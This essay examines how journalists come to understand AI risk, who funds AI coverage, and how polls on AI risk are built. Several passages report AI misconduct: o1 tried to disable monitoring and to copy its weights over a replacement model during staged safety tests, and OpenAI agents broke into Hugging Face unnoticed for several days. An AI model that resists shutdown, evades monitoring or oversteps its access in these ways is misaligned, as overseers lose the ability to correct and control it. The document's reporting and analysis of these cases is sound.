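Editors also limit how much technical detail journalists can include. Dandurand and colleagues counted newspaper articles and interviewed Canadian journalists, though they don't say how many they interviewed. One journalist told them that "there's only room for so much depth about technical issues". Another asked who could be better to talk about AI than the person making it, which helps explain why Yoshua Bengio's name appeared so often in the articles.

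None of these groups was a random sample, and all the interviews took place in 2023 or earlier. Reporters who would have refused to write about AI then have probably had to write several stories about it since.

### Six layers of understanding

Journalists who learn about AI risk add roughly six layers of understanding, each of which prevents some errors but not others. The layers don't have to come in a fixed order, and many reporters will have a later one but lack an earlier one.

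The most basic part of understanding AI risk is knowing the field's vocabulary and history. Karen Hao, who became one of the best-known AI reporters, started the beat at *MIT Technology Review* around 2018. In *How LLMs Are Breaking the News* (2024), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, she recalled that she began by "really not understanding AI much at all". She watched YouTube videos on what an algorithm is, how people train neural networks, and the field's milestones. A reporter who has done this can define her terms and notice when a press release misuses them. She still can't judge a new claim, and the history can mislead her. Researchers have made many failed predictions about AI since the 1950s, so she may assume the next one will fail too.

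In her first months, Hao also read five to ten papers a week from an open online archive where researchers post their work. She was mainly trying to pick up the terms and ideas that experts kept using, and she looked up whatever she didn't recognise. With practice, a reporter can compare a company's announcement with the research behind it, and ask how many experiments the team ran, what data it used, how often the system fails and on what kind of input. But almost anyone can post a paper, and a reader outside the field can't tell which ones experts take seriously.

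A journalist needs sources as well as background knowledge. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models that she had written with Emily Bender and others. *The New York Times*, Bloomberg and other outlets had already covered the dispute, but the reporter Karen Hao wanted to know what the paper said. A researcher named Deb Raji vouched for her, Bender sent her a copy, and within about a day Hao had published a summary that ordinary readers could follow. She had expected something damning but found a sober review of evidence that specialists mostly knew already, which made Google's reaction more interesting. Hao would not have had the paper without that contact, and she could hardly have explained it in a day without months of earlier reading. This account comes from Hao and Bender themselves, who told it together on Bender's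 podcast, and Bender was grateful for the coverage.

Hao has also said that she checks her understanding by explaining the research back to the researcher in her own words and letting the researcher correct her.

Journalists need to know what each source is qualified to speak about. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, made this point about Jacob Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus thought that after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon could testify to what many people there believed, but that other parts of his warning were speculative or outside his expertise. He complained that the media rarely separate the two. An interviewer could do so by asking Coxon what his colleagues said and asking someone else whether they were right. Relying on contacts to suggest sources can also introduce error,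 because they tend to recommend people who agree with them.

Testing systems is easier in AI than in most sciences, since anyone can open a chatbot. Cai and Nishal recommend a no-code audit in which the reporter changes the input and sees how the output changes. She might give a hiring program the same CV under two different names. A casual test is less reliable and can make a system look more or less capable than it is. Marcus had shown that GPT-2 was terrible at arithmetic and that GPT-3 proposed absurd solutions to everyday problems. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* that by 2023 GPT-4 answered all of Marcus's prompts correctly. Marcus replied that companies often train new models on the exact examples he publishes, and that the models still miss slight variations. A reporter can check that by inventing some variations, but her results may not hold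 for the next year's model.

The arguments that specialists take for granted are harder to learn. Many safety researchers think that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't fear death, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Researchers seldom spell this out, since their colleagues have heard it many times. An outsider who reads that a model resisted shutdown therefore tends to imagine a survival instinct or dismiss the story as science fiction. A reporter who knows the argument can explain it in a sentence. She can also raise the good objection that a model trained on human writing may just be imitating the many stories in which machines resist their makers. But as she learns the specialists' arguments, she may also take on their assumptions and stop noticing that they are assumptions.

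The last layer is reasoning about what would follow if a disputed claim were true. Joshua Rothman of *The New Yorker* did this in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, an April 2025 radio programme. In one scenario, AI learns to improve itself and arrives within a year or two, leaving people little opportunity to intervene. Rothman thought a functional government would step in, but that America didn't really have one. In the other, the technology takes longer, which leaves time for laws, for example against computers that pose as adults and prey on children, and for parents and teachers to say what they think schools are for. A reader who finds the fast scenario ridiculous can still use the slow one. A common problem is that other people repeat a scenario without saying that it depends on a disputed claim.

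### One safety report, read at each layer

Newton quoted two results from the safety report, or model card, that OpenAI published for its o1 model in December 2024. When testers led o1 to believe that it would be shut down for acting on its goal, and that its actions were monitored, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. When it found memos that called it misaligned and due for replacement, in 2% of cases it tried to copy itself by exporting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to overwrite the new model.

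The table gives invented sentences that a reporter might have written about o1 after adding each layer.

| Layer she has just added | What she might write | What she would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and history | "In some safety tests the language model o1 tried to copy itself 2% of the time." | Whether the 2% applies to ordinary use |
| Reading papers | "Testers gave o1 a goal and planted memos about its replacement. In 2% of these staged cases it tried to copy itself." | Why anyone would stage such a test |
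| Knowing whom to ask | "One researcher compares the test to crashing a car on purpose, to see what breaks." | Whether researchers outside that circle agree |
| Testing systems | "o1 solved a logic puzzle that had defeated the previous model." | Anything about shutdown, because a chat can't reproduce the test |
| Following specialists' arguments | "A system can't finish its task once it is off, so it might resist without any wish to live." | What anybody should do about it |
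| Reasoning from a disputed claim | "If later models did this outside a test, who would notice, and how soon?" | Whether later models will do it |

Reading the paper improves a journalist's understanding the most. Someone who reads "2% of the time" instead of "2% of staged cases" might think that one o1 user in fifty was watching an escape attempt. But a reporter who learns that the testers staged the cases may decide that the result is worthless, so she also needs someone who designs such tests to explain why they do it.

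Newton printed both percentages and wrote that the result was "probably no reason to panic", because, he said, OpenAI had given o1 free rein to be devious. He still thought it should give people some pause. His account was better than most headlines would have been, but he didn't explain why a model would do such a thing, and he could have learned with one call that Apollo Research, a separate organisation, ran the tests.

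In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company's employees did not know about it for several days. The agents were doing something different from what o1 did in its staged tests, but a reporter who had been asking since 2024 how quickly anyone would notice, the question in the bottom row, would have been well prepared for the story.

### The ladder of expertise

In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, the Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans give a more general account of such learning, with five levels of expertise.

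*Beer-mat knowledge* is a fact short enough to print on a beer mat. Someone who has it may be able to answer a quiz question but not a follow-up. *Popular understanding* comes from journalism and popular books, which convey the ideas but play down the doubts. *Primary source knowledge* comes from reading the papers themselves. *Interactional expertise* comes from long conversation with specialists, and it lets a person discuss the specialists' field competently without being able to do the work. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work.

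Collins and Evans saw the largest gap between primary source knowledge and interactional expertise, because a field's papers do not show which papers specialists ignore. Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In the 1990s Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the search, published a striking result in a proper physics journal. Specialists ignored it because they had long since stopped trusting his findings, but an outsider who only read the published papers could not have known that.

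Collins also tested himself in 2006, when he and a physicist each answered seven questions about gravitational waves and nine specialists compared the answers. Two took Collins for the physicist and seven couldn't decide.

The lower rungs match the layers well. Learning the vocabulary and history takes a reporter from beer-mat knowledge to popular understanding, and Hao gained primary source knowledge from the papers she read each week. A reporter who knows whom to ask and can follow specialists' arguments is close to interactional expertise. Reporters don't need to reach the top rung. Cai and Nishal argue that they don't even need to program, and that requiring it would discourage people from learning at all.

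Two of the layers have no matching rung on the ladder. One is testing systems, because outsiders can't try out a gravitational wave detector, while anyone can question a chatbot. The other is reasoning about what would follow from a disputed claim. The ladder measures knowledge of a speciality, and AI engineers don't specialise in what a country should do if machines took over most office work. A reporter who has covered unemployment or arms control may reason about such questions better than they do. Hao moved in this direction once her technical understanding was secure, turning to the people AI affects and to the money and power behind it. She now advises other journalists to cover AI like any other beat.

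The ladder is also difficult to apply to AI risk because the experts are divided. Collins's physicists were a single community who mostly agreed on what counted as good work, while a safety researcher at Anthropic and a critic such as Bender agree on much less. A reporter could talk with one side for years, pass Collins's test with that side's judges, and still not know what the other side considers obvious.

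### What moved four columnists

Between December 2024 and April 2025, four prominent American writers told general readers to take the prospect of very powerful AI more seriously. Because each gave reasons, these are the best-documented cases of commentators publicly changing their emphasis, though the evidence is only four people's accounts of themselves.

Newton went first, after spending a weekend among engineers, safety researchers and former officials at the Curve, a new conference in Berkeley. He left convinced that critics outside the industry and worriers inside it were having separate conversations. He thought the outsiders believed that AI "is fake and sucks", while the insiders believed it was real and dangerous. A file he kept of surprising real uses persuaded him "more than anything else". It was growing by one or two items a week, and included restoring a patient's lost voice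 and piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh.

The file is good evidence that AI is useful but weak evidence that it is dangerous. For the danger, Newton relied mostly on the o1 results and on an Amazon executive's remark that attempted cyberattacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. His division into two camps was also too simple. Willison (2024), a programmer's blog, passed on a reply by Benjamin Riley, who counted at least nine groups of sceptics, including one of people who enjoy working out what the systems can do and where they break. Marcus complained in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that Newton had published two hours after receiving a set of notes from him. Newton quoted some of what Marcus sent, and Marcus granted that parts of the essay were "dead-on", but two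 hours gave Newton little time to consider an expert's objections.

Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* already took AI seriously in 2023, when he told readers that nobody really understood these systems. By March 2025 he had changed his mind about how soon AGI might arrive. He said that "person after person", from AI companies and from government, had been telling him it was about to happen, and CJR summarised their estimate as two to three years. He had also tried Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports. He asked it about tensions between the American constitution and modern political parties, and judged the report at least as good as the median of what teams he had worked with could produce in days.

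Klein made the case in an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Joe Biden on AI. According to *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, Buchanan had been trying to convince journalists and policymakers to take the possibility more seriously. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter, used to work for Klein. Buchanan knew a lot, but he was also an advocate, and readers could have judged him better if they had known both.

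Kevin Roose, Klein's colleague, had reported the 2023 extinction statement. He gave the fullest account of a change of mind, in a column that the Oman Observer reprinted as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. "I used to scoff at the idea, too," he wrote. He was struck that people inside the AI companies were the most worried, whereas nobody at Twitter or Pinterest had warned him about their products in 2010. He noted that independent experts such as Geoffrey Hinton agreed with them. He could also see AI improving, both in his own work and in public test results. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 9% on one set of very hard competition maths problems, and o1, released months later, scored 74%.

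Rothman is the least clear case of a conversion. He had interviewed Hinton a couple of years before, and when David Remnick asked him on the radio programme how he could be so calm about AI, he answered that he was "pretty freaked out". He drew on the experience of smartphones. Schools were debating in 2025 whether to ban them, long after children had got used to them, and he wanted people outside the technology industry to argue about AI earlier than that.

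These four accounts are less independent than they look. Roose and Newton host a podcast together, and both attended the Berkeley conference. Roose cited Klein's verdict on Deep Research as evidence and named Klein's guest Buchanan among his independent experts. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Marcus said Klein was probably wrong and counted Roose and Newton among the many prominent people who already believed AGI was imminent. The four columnists announced the same view within five months, probably both because the evidence had become strong and because they were talking to the same people.

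### Can closeness pass for understanding?

The technology critic Max Read answered these writers in March 2025 in *the ai backlash backlash*. He agreed that AI had become more reliable and that blanket dismissal was annoying, but he objected to how they had formed their view of the future. People in the industry had been whispering about imminent breakthroughs for years, he wrote, and even the smartest of them had little credibility on timing. A writer who spends his days with such people can mistake hearing a forecast often for evidence that it is true.

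Read thought that trying the tools could mislead in a similar way. He quoted Arvind Narayanan, who said that chatbots' fluency once dazzled people and that Deep Research's report format now does, even though a ten-page paper is hard to fact-check. Read also noticed that Klein's example was of AI replacing people who work for Klein, rather than Klein himself. A manager skimming a report may be a worse judge of it than the person who would have to check the footnotes.

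Read disliked the term AGI most of all. It has no agreed test, and people use it for anything from a godlike machine to software that answers office emails. Microsoft and OpenAI had reportedly agreed on one of the few definitions anyone could verify, that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In an interview with CJR the following month, Read said that journalists should distance themselves somewhat from the industry instead of adopting its framework.

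Collins's test helps explain the worry because it measures whether a person can talk like a specialist. A reporter who had absorbed all of the specialists' mistakes would pass it as easily as one who had recognized them. But nobody gains interactional expertise without spending time among specialists, so a reporter can avoid the risk Read described only by knowing less.

In reply to the charge that he relied on sources with a stake in AI, Roose granted that executives profit from exaggeration but argued that enough credible people without a stake were saying similar things. He also argued that the timing mattered less than critics supposed, because most of the preparations he had heard proposed, such as better cybersecurity and rules against the worst harms, would still have been sensible if AGI came in 2036 instead of 2026.

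The argument for preparation is persuasive for measures that take little effort or are worth taking anyway. It is weaker for drastic measures, such as halting AI development, where acting ten years too early would mean large losses. Roose's best evidence was the maths scores and the o1 report, which readers can check without relying on his contacts, unlike what an engineer told a columnist at a party. Readers could reasonably ask any well-connected writer for some evidence they can check, and for a fair statement of the best argument against the writer's sources.

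Read's distance also had a drawback. In the same essay, he wrote that there was growing evidence that progress was slowing. The insiders he distrusted were saying the opposite, and they were right about that.

### Where they stood in 2026

Read, a sceptic, had partly changed his mind within a year. His account of why is also personal testimony, and it includes one of the reasons Roose had given, which was trying AI himself. Early in 2026 he used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions, to build a small program for his newsletter. The program would save him only about ten minutes a week, but he was impressed, and it made him think of other things he could now build. In a second essay, *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, he acknowledged that AI had advanced "by basically any metric".

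He did not change his mind about AGI. He still rejected the idea of a single moment after which everything changes, and thought AI might turn out more like deindustrialisation or the internet, a transformation over decades whose clearest effects are social and political. He believed that extreme views were becoming less common, with less talk of an existential "singularity" and fewer people calling AI a scam. That no longer described the public conversation by September, when extinction was leading the evening news. We can't tell from a week of headlines whether he was right about the technology.

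Roose went further in the direction he had already taken. In *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?*, a *New Republic* essay, Bacharach (2026) writes that Roose's new book argues that machines will soon surpass people, but Bacharach thinks the future is not yet set. After the attack on Hugging Face, Newton complained of "AI denialism" in his newsletter. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, and readers can weigh that as they would Buchanan's campaigning.

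The periods covered by the 2025 forecasts have not ended yet. Roose expected at least one company to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that it had built AGI. Klein's sources gave him a range of two to three years, which ends between March 2027 and March 2028.

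## How does specialist knowledge reach the general news, and who pays for it?

Few people who write about AI risk will spend years among researchers, as Harry Collins did with physicists, so most depend on the work of those who have. An idea typically starts in a paper, an online forum or a conversation, and a specialist newsletter explains it. AI reporters at large outlets pick it up there, and columnists, general reporters and television producers pick it up from them. The explanation gets shorter at each step. A growing share of the money that pays the people explaining these ideas comes from donors who fear advanced AI and from a company that builds it.

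### From the forums to the evening news

In Filan's *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, a podcast interview recorded shortly before the 2024 American election, the host observed that people in AI safety discuss many things that nobody has written down. Hashim's example was compute thresholds, rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He thought many experts had very good reasons for supporting them, but few had explained those reasons well, especially briefly.

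Hashim tries to fill such gaps with his newsletter, Transformer. Its weekly digest gives most items about a sentence and a link, and he writes longer articles on arguments he thinks deserve more attention. By September 2025 it had more than 6,000 subscribers, far fewer than a newspaper has readers. But they included journalists and policymakers, and *The New York Times*, Politico and the *Financial Times* had cited it, according to the Tarbell Center, the nonprofit that publishes it. Timothy B. Lee does similar work at greater length in Understanding AI.

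Hashim gave an example of the first part of this route. In 2024 people on Twitter were arguing about claims that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had made about SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic AI risk that the governor later vetoed. Hashim and the journalist Garrison Lovely thought some of the claims were very misleading, and published a reported article explaining why. People who had not followed the argument could then understand it, and reporters on other beats had an article to cite.

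Nobody seems to have traced a single idea from specialists to television, but Evan Hubinger's warning in September 2026 is a close example. His post gave no reasons for his numerical estimate. It also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is easier to check. The headlines reported the estimate but not the lack of a plan. ABC's introduction then left out that he was still responsible for the work.

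Sometimes the general news covers a story before specialists do. Reuters reported on Q* before any newsletter did, and Lee's explanation came weeks later. An idea can also matter without reaching television. *The Case for Journalism on AI*, a post from early 2025 by a new Tarbell employee, gives the example of Ian Hogarth's *Financial Times* article on the "race to god-like AI", which reportedly helped create the political will for a British government taskforce on advanced AI.

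Some ideas reach one part of the news without affecting the rest. Filan had noticed that magazines such as *The New Yorker* published sympathetic profiles of people who expect dangerous AI soon, while political coverage ignored them. He doubted that any big column in the past month had asked whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would handle such a catastrophe better. Hashim thought journalists treated the belief as something interesting that other people think. Filan compared it to a profile of Christians who expect the second coming, which doesn't lead columnists to ask which candidate would bring it sooner. A few days after the recording, a column of the kind he had thought missing did appear.

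### Too few reporters and too little time

Hashim estimated in early 2025 that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time, not counting those Tarbell paid for. He must have been counting strictly or guessing, because in the podcast he had named eight newspapers and technology publications that covered AI, and two full-time reporters at each would already make 16. There seems to be no newer count, but the number has almost certainly grown, since AI was one of the few subjects on which newsrooms wanted to expand. About a tenth of English-language news stories mention AI, so even if several hundred journalists now cover it, people who usually cover something else must write most of those stories.

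Lack of money is the main reason AI stories go unreported. Hashim said that AI reporters he knew had far more stories they wanted to do than time to do them, and that the news industry could not afford to hire enough people. Investigations suffer most because they take months and may come to nothing. The Tarbell Center argued in a 2025 appeal for donations that even a technology desk that knows AI well will tend to cover new models and funding deals before longer trends.

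AI companies make this worse by releasing new products while newsrooms are still building AI desks. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow that coverage lacks follow-up on whether the product worked, whether anyone used it, and what it cost them. By the time a reporter could find out, there is another product to write about. Charlie Warzel added that reporters tend to crowd onto the same story, because a subject that fills their own social media feed feels like one everyone is discussing. That may be part of why a dramatic resignation can lead the news for a week while a careful paper on the same danger gets no coverage.

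### Should researchers talk to the press?

Many researchers avoid reporters because they expect to be misquoted. Some AI journalists have urged them to reconsider, arguing that if a safety researcher's plan depends on companies, governments or voters doing something, those people have to hear about it, and most of them get their information from the news. One good quotation can connect a story about a chatbot and a suicidal user to the wider question of how companies test their models. Without a source, a reporter may not see that connection or may not have the authority to assert it. If careful researchers refuse to talk, the reporter will still need a quotation and will get it from a company's press office.

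Some people who work at AI companies tell themselves they would speak out if they saw something terrible. Speaking out would be much easier if they already knew a reporter they trusted.

The objection is partly moral. Suppose a computer program publishes whatever someone types, but turns one statement in ten into its opposite. A person who types only true statements still knows that some false ones will be published, so it isn't obvious that his honesty makes it right to use the program. Defenders of the press answer that reporters rarely reverse a quotation, because being caught would damage them, and that nine accurate statements may do more good than one false one does harm. But the false statement might be the most important of the ten. Critics also worry more about true quotations chosen to mislead than about invented ones.

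The two sides disagree about where mistakes occur. Defenders expect them in passages that get little scrutiny, such as a hurried paragraph on how a language model works, because reporters check their main claim most carefully. Some coverage from September 2026 suggests otherwise, since the worst mistakes about Hubinger's estimate were in a headline and a broadcast introduction, where the most people would see or hear them. Choosing an experienced AI reporter makes an accurate article more likely, but it doesn't protect a source from a headline someone else writes. A source who makes his own recording, and gets permission to publish it, can at least show what he said.

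Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, the organisation that tested OpenAI's o1 model, has found that training helps. He wrote on the Tarbell Center's fundraising page that several of its journalists had contacted him. They were often less experienced than their senior colleagues, but had read the paper, asked more critical questions and made far fewer factual errors. His account is useful because he is in a position to spot the errors, but it is one man's impression, given while he was recommending a $10,000 donation to the centre.

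### The Tarbell Center and the complaint to NBC

Cillian Crosson founded the Tarbell Center in 2022 and named it after Ida Tarbell, the journalist whose investigation of Standard Oil preceded the company's break-up. Its main programme places reporters in newsrooms and pays them. According to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, which describes the 2027–28 programme, fellows spend three months learning about AI and journalism, then nine months at an outlet. They earn between $75,000 and $120,000, or up to $135,000 if they are senior. In early 2025 the stipend was $50,000. Past hosts include *TIME*, Bloomberg, *The Guardian* and CBS News. The centre also gives grants for single projects and pays for residencies. A cryptocurrency reporter used one residency to retrain on AI.

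Nearly all of the Tarbell Center's money comes from people worried about advanced AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million received since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of it. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who is married to him, set it up to give away their wealth. Jaan Tallinn gave another 8%. Both donors are among the three whose influence Nirit Weiss-Blatt wanted reporters to mention.

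In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. A Tarbell fellow had written the story, and one of the nonprofits in it, the Future of Life Institute, was a Tarbell donor. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, but not about the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article.

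NBC should have included that disclosure from the start. The institute had given Tarbell $150,000, or about 0.6% of its income, and there is no sign that it knew about the story in advance. But readers of an article about how a company treats its critics would want to know that one of those critics had helped pay the reporter. The disclosure has no bearing on whether OpenAI made the threats, a point Crosson made when he accused the company of attacking independent reporting instead of answering its findings.

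The arrangement gives outlets trained reporters they could not otherwise afford, and their own editors decide what to publish. Tani found that fellows had produced scoops, and that some of their work was favourable to AI or critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Crosson told him that the centre never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Tani still thought that editors should hesitate to take reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view when trust in the media was at a record low. Semafor, where he works, had taken a Tarbell fellow itself and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

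The better objection concerns selection, which a firewall between donors and articles can do little about. Donors who may not choose a story can still help decide which kind of reporter gets a job. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical report from the same period, says the Tarbell centre judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Yet the centre's 2025 appeal listed journalists' scepticism about transformative AI among the reasons newsrooms would fail to cover the subject urgently enough. An applicant who understands the technology very well but thinks transformative AI is a fantasy might doubt that she was welcome. When a reader of the Tarbell employee's post warned against making support for journalism depend on such views, the employee called the warning "really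 fair pushback".

The *Examiner* also noted that NBC announced major layoffs a month after its fellow arrived. The outside money made a reporter on AI cheaper to keep than a reporter on another subject, though it did not necessarily cause any of the layoffs.

Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that the Tarbell Center would since give far more than before, spending that amount on newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027. It planned grants of $50,000 to $500,000, up from $1,000 to $20,000. The first of the larger grants, $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, a new NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, two of the columnists who told general readers in 2024 and 2025 to take powerful AI seriously. Roose said that Newton had worked with the center before and that it had not interfered, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10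 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Both men held their views before the grant, so it can't have caused them. But it helps those views reach more people, and listeners should be told about it.

Funders who fear AI can also have a financial interest in it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the American site ZeroHedge, describes a *New York Times* opinion article about Anthropic's staff, published in November 2026 on the day the company priced its shares for its stock market debut. The writer had earlier received $50,000 from Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation whose Anthropic shares were worth more than $55 million when trading opened, and the article did not mention this. Omidyar Network replied that its resident reporters have full editorial autonomy, and there is no direct evidence that it influenced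 the article. If the account is right, the case for disclosure was stronger than in the NBC dispute, because the funder stood to gain if the company in the story succeeded.

### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI has complained about Tarbell's money, but it also spends a good deal on journalism itself. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) calls it the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. He estimates that it has recently given US newsrooms $25 million in cash grants, many times what Microsoft or Google has given. Tofel formerly ran the business side of ProPublica, an investigative newsroom. His clients have included the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, which both distribute OpenAI's money.

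| Recipient | What OpenAI gives | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project | $5 million and $5 million in credits from 2023, then another $5 million and $3 million in credits | AI tools and training for nonprofit local newsrooms |
| Lenfest Institute | a further $5 million and $5 million in credits in September 2026 | AI engineers at large local news organisations |
| Axios | an undisclosed sum | new local newsrooms |
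| Journalism schools at the City University of New York and Northwestern University | more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions | graduate students and staff |
| WAN-IFRA, a global news trade group | training, technical help and credits | more than 165 newsrooms outside the United States |

The credits can be spent only on OpenAI's products. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* quotes Tom Rubin, who is in charge of intellectual property and content at the company, saying the deals show that "the technology can benefit society". OpenAI (2026) announced the gift to the two journalism schools on 8 September. The company has also trained reporters at the conferences of several American journalists' associations. In October its foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, with community journalism as one of three priorities. Grantees may choose any company's AI tools or none, according to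 OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

In a licensing deal, a publisher lets an AI company use its articles. By January 2025 OpenAI had various agreements with 19 publishers and news organisations, including AP, *The Atlantic* and *Le Monde*, Nieman Lab reported. Its deal with Axios that month combined licensing with funding. ChatGPT could answer questions with attributed summaries of Axios stories, and OpenAI would pay for newsrooms in four cities for three years, the first time it had funded newsrooms directly. In December 2026 it agreed to fund 14 more newsrooms, with over 20 reporting jobs (Fischer, 2026, *OpenAI funds Axios Local expansion to 14 new markets*).

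*The New York Times* and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. A news company may therefore have a financial interest when it reports on OpenAI, because it sells to OpenAI, takes its grants or is suing it.

Most of this money, unlike Tarbell's, doesn't pay for stories about AI. A local reporter in Pittsburgh whose salary comes from OpenAI will mostly write about Pittsburgh. But she may also have to cover a data centre, and her newsroom might not survive if the money stopped. Tofel thinks it will stop eventually, as Facebook's did. He assumes that OpenAI regards the grants as marketing that might also soften demands for regulation. He advises newsrooms that launch a tool OpenAI paid for to tell readers so, and he wants anyone who takes the money to spend more on holding AI companies to account.

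The recipients say they remain independent. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires donors to accept the editorial independence of the newsrooms the project supports. Ben Werdmuller was a senior technology director at ProPublica when it joined the Lenfest programme. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026), he wrote that he never felt any need to abandon a very cautious approach to AI. His account is about how a newsroom uses AI, and a programme could have no effect on that but still make an editor hesitate over a hostile story.

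### Does the money change the coverage?

Grant funding almost certainly changes how much coverage there is. Tarbell had 16 fellows in its 2025 cohort. They increased the number of full-time AI journalists by 80% if Hashim was right that there were only 20 others, and by 8% if there were 200. Funders also seem to expect results. The Tarbell employee wrote that grantmakers valued one more AI journalist above one more researcher on AI policy or technical safety.

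It is much harder to establish whether funding slants the stories, and there appears to be no study of it. The *Examiner* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. AI reporters would be expected to cover those topics often, and the newspaper did not compare the fellows with other reporters. Its examples included deepfakes, biased models, cheating and the energy use of data centres. Reporters without Tarbell's money regularly cover these subjects too, and critics who think extinction is a distraction want more coverage of them.

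A useful comparison would match each fellow with a colleague on the same desk and have coders count the topics, sources and errors in their articles without knowing who wrote which. But people who apply to Tarbell may already have cared about AI risk. The centre could solve this problem by drawing lots among equally good finalists and comparing the later work of those who won a place with that of those who did not.

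For OpenAI's money, a researcher could compare outlets before and after a deal. Suppose 40% of an outlet's articles about OpenAI quote a critic of the company before the deal and 30% do afterwards. At similar outlets without a deal, the share falls from 40% to 35% over the same months. The change linked to the deal is then:

(30 − 40) − (35 − 40) = −5 percentage points

The second bracket removes the effect of anything that affected everybody, such as a quiet period without scandals. A result from one outlet would mean little, but the same pattern at a dozen would be hard to dismiss.

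The examples so far don't show an obvious effect of these deals on coverage. AP had an agreement with OpenAI and still reported Coxon's accusation that the company was gambling with people's lives, and Axios discloses its deal when it covers OpenAI. But big stories are a poor test, because no outlet could ignore them without embarrassment. Pressure would more likely keep a reporter from proposing a small investigation, and a content analysis can't count articles that nobody wrote. Detecting that would take interviews or internal emails, like the ones that showed what OpenAI's staff had told executives before the July attack.

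## How is public opinion on AI risk measured, and what does it show?

Polls in 2026 found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. These figures don't conflict, because the pollsters asked different questions. A columnist could make the public seem frightened or indifferent by choosing which figure to cite, so readers need to know the question behind a figure to interpret it.

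### How a poll is made

Pollsters estimate public opinion by interviewing a small sample of people, and the safest way to choose the sample is at random. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, chose American households at random for its AmeriSpeak panel and contacted them by post, email, telephone and in person, according to the notes to a July poll (AP-NORC, 2026). NORC's list covers about 97% of the household population. For a May survey, interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

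The polling company YouGov uses an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys for pay, and selects members to represent the adult population (YouGov, 2025). This is quicker and cheaper, but people who enjoy taking surveys may differ from others of the same age, education and voting history.

No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters correct for the difference by weighting the responses. Suppose people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 100 of the 1,000 adults in a poll. The pollster counts each young respondent twice and each of the others as slightly less than one person. If 60% of the young respondents and 40% of the others are concerned about AI, the raw result is 42% and the weighted result is 44%.

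The margin of error shows how far a result could be off by the luck of the draw:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. For 1,000 people who split evenly, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,000), or 3.1 percentage points. If the pollster repeated the poll many times, about 95% of the results would fall within that distance of the true figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

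Weighting widens the margin of error because some people's answers count more than others'. Pollsters call this the design effect. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.67 for its summer survey of 1,320 adults, which made the survey only as precise as a purely random sample of about 790. Its margin of error was therefore 3.5 points, rather than the 2.7 given by the formula alone.

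Some pollsters don't account for weighting in their margins of error. A May poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov and a September poll for Politico each had 2,064 respondents, but the first stated a margin of 2.7 points and the second 2.2. The standard formula without an adjustment for weighting gives 2.2, so Politico's pollster apparently made no adjustment. A smaller stated margin therefore doesn't mean a poll is more precise. For opt-in panels, any margin is only a rough guide because the sample isn't random.

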